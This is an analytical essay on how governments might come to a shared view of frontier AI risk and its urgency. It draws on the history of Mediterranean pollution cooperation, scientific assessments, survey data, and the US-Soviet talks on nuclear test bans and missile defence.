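# Building a shared international perception of AI risk and its urgency

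## What a shared perception of risk means

Governments disagree about how dangerous the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, which dangers deserve attention first and how soon anyone has to act. Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One of the dangers at issue is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the summer of 2024 there was no global consensus even on what "AI safety" means, because national definitions reflect different political values and priorities, according to *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from the London research institute Chatham House.

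Can governments that start this far apart come to a similar view of the dangers? If so, can they do it gradually, through evidence and talks, or does it take a disaster? States have faced similar problems over nuclear weapons, acid rain, the ozone layer, climate change and pandemics, with mixed results.

Several governments share a perception of a risk when they have similar views of what the danger is, how large it is and how soon they must respond, and each knows that the others agree. Governments can hold similar views without knowing that they do.

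### Facts, stakes, urgency and remedy

Governments can agree about a danger in at least four ways. They can agree on the facts, or what is happening and what causes it. They can agree on the stakes, or how much would be lost if the danger came about. They can agree on the urgency, or how soon action is needed for it still to help. And they can agree on the remedy.

Two states on the same sea can agree on how much mercury is in the fish and still disagree about how serious it is. If one depends on fishing and tourism and the other on heavy industry, the first may see a ruinous loss and the second a tolerable one. Even if the second state comes to accept that the loss would be grave, it may think the mercury builds up slowly enough to leave twenty years for a response, while its neighbour thinks that mercury stays in the seabed once it sinks there, so every year of delay counts. If they also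 agree on the urgency, they may still disagree about whether to limit what each factory discharges or only what ends up in the water, and about who pays.

Urgency is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because it depends on the remedy as well as the danger. If a government expects serious harm in T years, and a remedy takes L years to agree, build and put into effect, the government has T − L years before it must start. Two governments may both expect the harm in ten years, but disagree about how long a remedy takes. If one believes it takes two years and the other believes it takes eight, the first will conclude that it can wait eight years and the second that it can wait only two. They will misunderstand each other about timing even though they share the same forecast and the same view of the stakes.

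A shared perception, as defined above, covers facts, stakes and urgency but deliberately leaves out the remedy. Governments may agree about a danger and still bargain for years over what to do. They also sometimes sign the same agreement for different reasons, without seeing the danger the same way. Chatham House expected that states would never fully agree on a single definition of AI safety, but held that they could still cooperate.

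### Whose perception, and who knows about it

Whether a perception of risk is shared depends on whose views are compared. Experts in rival countries may agree with one another while their ministers do not, and the public may worry more or less than officials about a particular risk. A survey of researchers is therefore poor evidence of what governments think, and an opinion poll is not much better. Officials in different ministries also worry about different things, so "the government believes" is shorthand for the judgement on which its leaders are prepared to act.

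Then there is the gap between private belief and common knowledge. Common knowledge is a state in which each party believes something, knows that the others believe it, and knows that the others know this. (Logicians continue the chain without end; for diplomacy the first few links do most of the work.)

Two governments may each privately think that a technology is too dangerous to develop at full speed, yet both may do so because neither knows what the other thinks. Suppose each values joint restraint at 3, full-speed development at 2 whatever the other does, and restraint on its own at 0. If a government puts the chance that the other will hold back at p, restraint is worth 3p to it, so it will hold back only if p is above two thirds. A joint public statement can raise p, and so can a report that officials of both countries approve in the same room, even if nobody there learns anything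 new about the technology.

Common knowledge is not always enough. If carrying on while the other side holds back were worth 4, with the other payoffs unchanged, each government would do better by carrying on whatever it expected the other to do, and knowing each other's fears would no longer help. The governments would need a way to check on each other, penalties, or a change in what they stand to gain.

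### Epistemic communities and the Mediterranean

The best-known explanation in political science of how governments might come to judge a danger alike came from a study of marine pollution.

In 1975 most of the governments around the Mediterranean adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme of joint monitoring, planning and treaty-making under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). A convention against pollution followed in 1976. Sewage, oil and industrial waste were polluting the sea by the early 1970s, but the states around it had seemed unlikely to act together. Israel was in open conflict with its Arab neighbours, Greece and Turkey were at odds over Cyprus, and Algeria had won its independence from France only in 1962, after a long war. The pollution also divided them. Governments on the poorer shores suspected that controls designed by northern countries would hold back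 their industries, and Algeria's leaders paid little attention to foreign reports of pollution.

In *Do regimes matter?* (1989), the political scientist Peter Haas traced what happened next. UNEP gave laboratories around the sea equipment and training so that each country's own marine scientists could take part in the measuring. It was harder for ministers to dismiss findings from their own institutes. Governments were setting up environmental agencies in the same years, and they drew on these scientists for advice and staff. Once in government, the scientists pressed for stricter controls at home and worked as a coalition with their counterparts abroad. On Haas's account, the plan gave power to a group of experts who redirected their governments towards new objectives, and national policies converged. The change was clearest on the southern shore. Algeria, which had not signed the convention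 of 1976, joined it in 1981 and passed a general environmental law two years later. Egypt created a national environment agency in 1982.

Haas used the term epistemic community for such a group, a network of recognised experts, often from several countries, who advise governments. In his *Introduction* to an issue of *International Organization* on the subject, Haas (1992) listed four things that the members share. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act. They hold the same beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results. They use the same standards for judging whether a claim is sound. They also pursue a common policy aim, presumably because they believe people will be better off for it. The shared values and policy aim distinguish an epistemic community from a scientific discipline. Two oceanographers may accept the same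 data and methods but not belong to the same epistemic community if only one of them wants the discharge to stop and works to stop it.

The mechanism starts when officials face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, and their success in handling it depends on what other states do. They need someone to explain how a physical or social process works and where a given action would lead, which raw figures and guesses about a rival's intentions do little to explain. Experts who can do this gain influence either by telling decision-makers directly where the national interest lies or by describing the problem so that decision-makers work it out for themselves. Officials in one state may then influence those in another. If the experts also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the period of uncertainty, and cooperation may persist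 after the states that first pushed for it have lost the power to compel it.

This is a theory of gradual convergence, which makes it attractive for AI. But Haas himself wrote that how far states follow experts' preferences still depends strongly on the distribution of power between those states. He pointed to G. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped shape the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, where experts could agree only in areas that were not politically contested. Marine pollution in the 1970s was more or less such an area, but frontier AI is much less obviously one because of its commercial and military value. Chatham House argued that exchanges between scientists can make discussions of AI safety less political, but warned in the same piece that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame supposedly independent experts.

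The Mediterranean evidence also leaves some doubt about the direction of cause. Governments may have hired marine scientists because they had already decided to take pollution seriously. Haas and the other contributors to the 1992 issue tried to address this by comparing the same country over time, and countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The design is sensible, but with so few countries it cannot rule out every other difference between them as the cause. The countries' policies converged, but that alone does not show that the water became cleaner. Even so, looking back after forty years of Mediterranean cooperation, Balsiger, Cugusi and VanDeveer judged that the idea that networks of experts can shape policy was still highly relevant, and noted that scholars now apply it well beyond the environment.

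### Three tests of a scientific assessment

Experts often reach governments through scientific assessments, which are organised reviews that state what is known, what is disputed and how confident the experts are. Many assessments change nothing. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) sets out three tests that an assessment has to pass with its users. An assessment is credible if users believe the science, salient if it answers questions they have, and legitimate if they think its makers worked fairly and considered users' values and circumstances. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell, 2006), a comparative study, also found all three important to an assessment's influence on policy.

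The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s failed because it lacked salience for its main audience, the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored the result. Bad timing can have the same effect, since even a good answer is of little use before the issue is on anyone's agenda or after the decision has been made.

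The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, struggled with legitimacy in its early years. Its founders had focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their countries. Better science could not have resolved this complaint, because it was about who took part.

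The clearest case about credibility in Cash and colleagues concerns an aquifer under the Great Plains of the United States, from which farmers have been pumping too much water. In south-western Nebraska, farmers and state managers asked modellers questions such as how capping pumping or switching from corn to wheat would affect the water level. Federal scientists built the models under peer review, local technicians supplied readings from the wells, and the users trusted the results. In Texas, several water districts had concluded by the late 1990s that they needed to regulate pumping, but they had no close ties to the universities, the federal scientists or the state. They lacked information credible enough, or relevant enough, to convince their own constituents. The problem was more a shortage of credible and salient science than a rejection of science. District officials agreed that they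 had to act but did not know which remedy would work.

Most users of an assessment cannot check the science themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part, which organisations backed it and whether particular interests seemed to influence it. They judge its legitimacy by similar signs. A government that calls an assessment unsound may therefore be objecting to its rivals' role in writing it.

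The tests can also conflict. Bringing officials in to frame the questions makes an assessment more salient, but may make it look political and so less credible. Keeping officials out has the opposite effect. Wider participation can improve fairness and bring in knowledge that the assessors lacked, but it can also make the questions too broad to be useful to anyone. Cash and colleagues found that an assessment has to meet some minimum on all three tests for several audiences at once, and they admitted that they had no formula for doing this. They also noticed that people more readily accept information as credible, relevant or fair when others already accept it. This favours a gradual approach, because one government's acceptance can make the next one's easier.

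### Four explanations of convergence

Expert assessments are only one possible reason governments come to see a danger the same way. The histories of earlier dangers offer four explanations to compare.

The first is shared science, in which experts in different countries work from the same evidence, reach the same conclusions and persuade their governments. The second is damage at home, when a government changes its mind after finding harm on its own territory and among its people. The third is a change in costs and interests. A government finds a danger easier to acknowledge when a remedy becomes cheap or a domestic industry stands to profit from the remedy. The fourth is shock, when a sudden, visible harm or near miss changes what governments focus on.

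The first three can work slowly, and governments can support them by paying for joint research, monitoring their own territory or investing in cheaper remedies, but nobody can schedule a shock. The explanations overlap, and even the Mediterranean case fits more than one. The scientists there shared their methods and conclusions, as Haas emphasised, but they were also measuring pollution off their own coasts, and UNEP was paying for part of the equipment.

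## How governments and publics see AI risk today

The official positions of 2025 and 2026 differ more over what governments should deal with first than over whether AI can do harm. The United States puts adoption and technological leadership first, and leaves security testing of frontier models voluntary. China sets security rules while developing AI at home and offering other countries access to it. The European Union (EU) regulates AI according to how risky each use is. Many developing countries worry most about lacking the technology or depending on foreign companies for it.

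### Four official positions

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. Officials decide through a classified process which systems count as "covered frontier models", and developers can volunteer to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to such a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), noted that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond working out whether a model is covered. Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity flaws. This suggests that the administration was thinking more about hacking than about loss of control.

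Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, and it requires an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Presumably the officials behind that rule see slow adoption as a danger too. The federal government has been less hands-off in practice than the order implies. A federal centre has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models before release, and this summer the government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

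China deals with extreme dangers mainly through technical standards. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a security framework in 2025 that lists loss of control among the risks of AI. When Chinese officials address other governments, they talk more about development. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the country's economic planning agency released a plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including security governance, computing and open ecosystems. Participants in an expert dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought Beijing was treating AI as it had treated earlier information technologies, spreading it quickly at home and presenting itself abroad as an open partner. They also noted that Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same categories that international scientific reports use.

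The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems. The Act is built around preventing harm to people's safety and rights, although its separate obligations for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to addressing worries about frontier AI. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months but let the transparency rules take effect on 2 August. The delay is only weak evidence that European governments now think the danger is smaller, because preparations for applying the Act were also behind schedule. European standards bodies approved the first technical standard supporting it only this summer.

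Developing countries have far fewer AI resources than the United States and China. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the same concentration in advanced chips and AI capabilities. Governments without these resources have to rely on foreign models, and a foreign government can interrupt their access, as the hold on Fable 5 showed.

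The complaint is also about who writes the rules. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, acknowledged in its press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in designing the frameworks that govern it. In the summary published as *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs of the dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, listed gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and asked for capacity, "not access alone". Without that capacity, a country can have access to a chatbot but nobody who can judge whether it is safe to use in a hospital.

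### Capacity or safety first?

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers asked governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and others for written submissions, and received 1,532, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, as ITU reported.

Respondents chose priorities for action rather than rating how much they care about safety, so the ranking does not show that governments care less about safety than everyone else does. The submission from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reproduces the question. The question listed seven themes, including "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and "AI capacity-building", and respondents could select at most four as their priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". They did not have to put the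 four in order, so the ranking presumably comes from counting how many respondents in each group picked each theme.

Ranking themes by how many respondents chose them can mislead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85 of 100 governments pick capacity-building and 80 pick safety, while 60 of 100 companies pick safety and 50 pick capacity-building. Safety ranks first only among the companies, even though a larger share of the governments chose it. The real shares may be quite different, but ITU published the order of the themes without the counts.

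The question is also about what an organisation wants to work on, which depends on its strengths as well as its fears. The OECD said its own selection reflected its "potential contribution" to the dialogue. A finance ministry with no AI researchers might consider loss of control a grave danger and still leave safety to others. The safety theme is also broad, so one respondent may have had biological weapons in mind and another a faulty benefits system.

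Governments do not speak for everyone in their countries. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a coalition's submission, calls for agreed "AI red lines", a list of uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. It describes this as a critical outcome for the meeting.

In the ranking, more of the governments that replied wanted help with capacity than wanted any other single thing. They would probably not welcome a plan that offered only restraint. But capacity and restraint may conflict less than the ranking suggests. Mediterranean governments found pollution harder to dismiss after UNEP had equipped their own scientists to measure it. Training and equipment for testing AI systems might make AI risk harder to dismiss too, though a data centre that a government builds to catch up with its neighbours probably would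 not.

### What publics say

Two large surveys compare public feeling about AI across countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. Across countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. Pew did not survey China.

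Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026 and found that 52% were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 50% a year earlier. Sampling error alone could explain the difference.

The other survey does include China. The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026. It asked whether they agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, that they make them excited, so respondents could agree with both. It also asked how likely they thought AI was to replace their current job within five years. The table gives the percentages for some of the countries.

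| Country | Nervous | Excited | Think AI likely to replace their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67 | 26 | 20 |
| United States | 64 | 33 | 25 |
| India | 63 | 79 | 58 |
| Great Britain | 62 | 29 | 22 |
| Brazil | 41 | 52 | 42 |
| China | 40 | 83 | 52 |
| South Korea | 40 | 74 | 40 |
| Japan | 31 | 47 | 36 |
| 32-country average | 50 | 51 | 35 |

Indians are almost as nervous about AI as Americans and more than twice as likely to be excited about it. A question that makes people choose between the two feelings would hide this. Brazil looks worried in Pew's survey and fairly relaxed in Ipsos's, although the surveys also differ in date and sample. A ranking of countries by public concern is therefore likely to change with the question asked.

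Neither the concern question nor the nervousness question mentions catastrophe or loss of control. People may be nervous about fraud, fake videos or their children's schooling and still dismiss the idea of AI escaping control. Others may take that possibility seriously but think it unlikely, and feel mostly excited. General nervousness doesn't closely track even an ordinary fear such as losing a job. More than half of Chinese respondents think AI is likely to replace their job, twice the American share, yet far fewer Chinese than American respondents are nervous about AI. We can infer very little from a general measure of concern about the stakes people have in mind, and nothing about how soon they think anyone has to act.

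Public concern also does not always become state policy, and other factors evidently matter a good deal. South Koreans were the least concerned public in Pew's survey, but their country has passed an AI law with special provisions for the most powerful systems. Americans were among the most concerned, but their federal government relies on a voluntary scheme. The Chinese public is very excited about AI, and the government regulates it closely.

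Officials may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear the voters. Voters who dislike AI may not care enough to choose a party over it, or may disagree about the remedy. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, while many of the rest were unsure. Voters who worry about AI but distrust the regulator also do not put clear pressure on anybody. Pew Research Center found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not.

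### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two leading AI powers describe AI risks and governance in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. In April 2024, bilingual researchers collected laws, draft laws, standards and company papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people. Reading line by line, they marked 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing it. Two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

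They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and systems that users know too little about. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions), the difficulty of explaining what a system does, and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. It was weak on privacy. Overall, the two countries overlapped more on the everyday quality of AI products than on the dangers that frighten people most.

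The passages about weapons show that two governments can name the same danger and mean different things by it. American officials asked how much easier AI makes it to build a chemical or biological weapon than searching the internet does. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models on hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach measures how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, while the institute's checks whether a model produces forbidden text, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft. The researchers found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but far more discussion of these risks in the American documents.

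The study is an imperfect guide to what the two governments think today. Almost half of the Chinese passages came from companies, compared with about 12% of the American ones, so the comparison is partly between Chinese firms and American officials. Many of the American passages came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged this, observed that the new administration avoided the word "safety", and quoted Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". The American government may therefore have dropped some of the views they found the two countries shared, at the same time as Chinese officials were writing more about loss of control.

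A more optimistic account, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, appeared in July 2026. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) reposted it from Forbes with a disclaimer that the views were the author's own. The article argues that the major powers are converging on four extreme dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. It cites laws in Brazil and South Korea, frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, and debates in the US Congress. It also cites thresholds in several countries, at around 10²⁶ training calculations, above which a model would receive extra scrutiny.

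The convergence may be at least partly real. Official Chinese documents deal with advanced systems more directly than they did in early 2024, and neither government has reason to want terrorists to have a biological weapon. But the evidence does not fully support the claim. Some of the frameworks come from a company or a laboratory, and the American threshold comes from a discussion draft. A heading in the article describes the four risks as ones that "nobody disputes", but the text below it calls the fourth, loss of control, the most debated. Siddiqui and colleagues had found that concern about manipulation was widespread in the United States but that recognition of it was limited in China.

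Specialists also disagree. Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

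Even if the documents matched perfectly, they would not amount to a shared perception of risk, because a passage in a Chinese technical standard does little to assure U.S. officials that Chinese leaders are worried. Diplomats can still start from the overlap, probably with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which each side can describe as threats from a third party.

### Two rival groupings

The United States and China are also each forming groups of countries. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its members sign a non-binding declaration. Ten more joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth.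 One of the first projects would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by tracking where they come from, starting with the ports and customs of Panama.

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement at the Shanghai conference a year later, and its headquarters will probably be there. Chinese officials present WAICO as a partner that will help countries build their own AI and close an "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. This matches the priorities of the governments that ranked capacity-building first.

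Both groupings ask their members to worry about supply. Pax Silica focuses on who provides chips and minerals and whether they keep arriving, while WAICO focuses on whether poorer countries will have AI of their own. Neither treats loss of control as its main concern, although the Chinese cooperation plan includes security.

It is not clear how much either Pax Silica or WAICO has to offer. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the July dialogue complained that Pax Silica had no public framework or roadmap. They said many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models. They thought WAICO was more for show, with no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. They also said China had so far done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Several feared that the two groups together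 would make AI governance look like a choice between two camps.

Membership in an international AI grouping does not reliably show how a government sees AI risk. The EU has a binding AI Act, yet it belongs to a grouping led by a country that has ruled out compulsory licensing. A country can also join WAICO for the training and computing power without forming any view about loss of control over AI.

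## Nuclear tests and missile defence: the United States and the Soviet Union, 1954–1972

Writers on AI governance often draw lessons from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Some writers propose an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and others would control advanced chips much as governments control uranium. One group adapts nuclear deterrence to AI, with rival powers restraining each other by threatening to disable each other's AI projects.

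The comparison has limits. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, and software is much harder to inspect than uranium. Several writers add that governments disagree about AI's risks, whereas they were united in their response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. This last contrast seems overdrawn, because the American and Soviet governments both knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and still could not agree on how to control it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would take over all dangerous nuclear work. Soviet leaders rejected it because they saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance.

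Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example as a warning against plans that lock in one country's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means. The United States and the Soviet Union had to develop such an idea for nuclear weapons. They partly succeeded through two long arguments, about nuclear tests and missile defence, and scientists from both countries took part in both.

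### Fallout and the pressure for a test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years scientists found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk produced far from any test site.

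The fallout was a shock, but scientists still disagreed about how much harm small doses of radiation did when spread over whole populations.

The Soviet government had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s. At the end of March 1958 it announced that it was stopping testing, days after finishing its most extensive series so far. This put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were not ready to decide on a halt. They agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should first work out whether anyone could detect cheating on a ban.

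Both sides also had reasons unrelated to fallout for wanting a test ban. In April 1958 Eisenhower's science advisers reported that a ban would preserve an American technical lead for several years, if the United States first finished the tests planned for that summer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported at the time that some State Department officials thought a ban would suit Moscow too, because it could stigmatise the weapons with which the West offset the larger Soviet army and help keep West Germany and China from getting the bomb.

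### What the Geneva experts agreed on

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that it was in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The Americans, British, French and Canadians formed a single team. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations, but these only presented papers.

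In about seven weeks of meetings, the scientists from the hostile blocs studied four ways of detecting a nuclear explosion: sampling the air for radioactive debris, picking up the pressure wave, recording the tremor in the ground, and detecting the burst of radio waves. They concluded that a network of control posts using these methods could police a ban, which gave their governments a common technical basis for a treaty. Eisenhower accepted the conclusion, and on 22 August he announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year once negotiations began. The negotiations opened on 31 October.

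Its weak point was underground testing. When a bomb explodes deep in rock, most of the debris stays there, so seismographs become the main means of detection. But seismographs also record earthquakes. The experts hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. The method works only if the first movement stands out from the ground's constant background trembling.

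The experts had based their underground findings on data from a single American test, Rainier. In October 1958 the United States fired more underground shots in the Hardtack II series, and the signals were weaker than the experts had expected from Rainier. A given explosion would therefore look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. The planned network would leave many more suspicious tremors unresolved each year, and inspectors would have to visit more sites to check them.

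James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists at Geneva, told senior American officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the old, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Eisenhower's science advisers made the findings public on 5 January 1959. Later that month Macmillan told the House of Commons that the findings threw doubt on whether the planned system could detect small underground explosions (Hansard, 1959). He added that the Soviet negotiators had received the data, with a suggestion that experts study them.

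The new findings looked suspicious from Moscow because they came from only one side, just after the two sides had settled the matter, and supported a demand for more inspectors on Soviet soil. American officials were also thinking about appearances. At the meeting where Fisk spoke, one argument was that the United States would look far better if the talks broke down over controls than over a link between the test ban and wider disarmament. When scientists from the two countries met again in 1959, they argued openly about the data, the instruments and the theory.

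Better evidence undid an agreement that scientists had reached on thin evidence. The American seismologists had good reason to revise the estimate, but the Soviet side had taken no part in producing the new data. Cash and colleagues would probably call the result a failure of legitimacy as much as of credibility.

### The treaty of 1963

For almost three years neither government tested nuclear weapons, although they had no treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In October 1962 the Americans discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war.

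Both leaders were more willing to make a deal after the crisis, but they still disagreed about how many inspections a ban on underground tests needed. Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year to suspicious sites. The Americans came down to seven and would not go lower.

In the summer of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up trying to agree on a ban on underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed with Britain in Moscow on 5 August, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Each government could detect the banned kinds of test from outside the other's territory, so they did not have to agree on how many inspectors to admit. The scientific dispute over monitoring underground tests continued after the treaty. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most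 important technical problems in monitoring a ban on all tests had appeared by 1963. Governments did not open such a treaty for signature until 1996.

In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a partial test ban of the kind adopted in 1963. Coming so close to war surely changed what Kennedy and Khrushchev were prepared to risk at home, but the crisis seems to have made an existing proposal acceptable rather than produced a new one. The treaty was a modest measure that ended most of the fallout, which had frightened the public, but the United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

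France and China stayed out of the treaty. Their leaders wanted arsenals of their own, and the treaty would have made it harder to develop the weapons that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, although both had ample information about fallout.

### How a defence can make a first strike tempting

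By the early 1960s both superpowers were also working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which intercept incoming nuclear missiles. A number of American scientists and strategists came to think that ABMs were dangerous, even though they only destroy other weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. If neither has missile defences, the attacker can expect the remaining 100 to hit its cities. No sensible government would accept that, so neither attacks.

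Now suppose each country has enough interceptors to stop 100 missiles. A country that strikes first can stop all 100 that its victim has left, and in theory it escapes unharmed. If it waits and the other side fires all 1,000 missiles first, its interceptors stop 100 and the other 900 get through.

The interceptors stop the same number of missiles in both cases, but they turn a ruinous outcome into a survivable one only for the side that strikes first. The side that waits is ruined even with them. In a crisis, each government would know that this was true for both sides, so even a government that did not want a war might fire first for fear that the other was about to. Strategists call the absence of this temptation crisis stability.

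ABMs would also speed up the arms race. To be sure of landing 100 missiles after a surprise attack, each country in the example would now need 200 to survive. If an attack still destroyed nine missiles in ten, a country would have to double its arsenal to 2,000. Its rival would then want more interceptors and more missiles. Building more warheads is the simplest and cheapest way to counter a defence, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of whether unofficial talks changed Soviet policy.

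Both arguments depend on what planners believe about the interceptors. A defence that doesn't work can still set off a build-up if the other side thinks it might work. The first argument also assumes that nuclear forces exist to deter an attack by being able to survive it. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so its officers had little reason to worry about making a first strike tempting.

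### Kosygin at Glassboro

In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson had held back from full ABM development to leave room for talks, and he wanted to set a date for them. He asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to make the case over lunch. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin at the meal as "bemused".

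Kosygin was also unconvinced. According to the summary in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, he told Johnson that ABMs were not the root of the trouble and that offensive weapons were much more to blame. He said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of a "commercial approach". McNamara and Johnson both replied that they wanted to limit offensive weapons as well. Two days later Kosygin was still objecting to talks about "defensive systems only", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also wanted to deal with the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first, and Johnson left without a date for arms talks.

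An earlier conversation suggests that Kosygin did understand the argument. In February 1967 he had discussed ABMs in London with the prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the foreign secretary, George Brown. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record. According to these notes, Kosygin said he "fully understood" the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons. He also called ABMs "very costly" and said he did not want to develop them.

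He rejected the conclusion anyway. He said that money saved on defence would go into offence, and that nuclear war would be "neutralized" if every country could perfect its defences. He called it obscurantism and misanthropy to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper.

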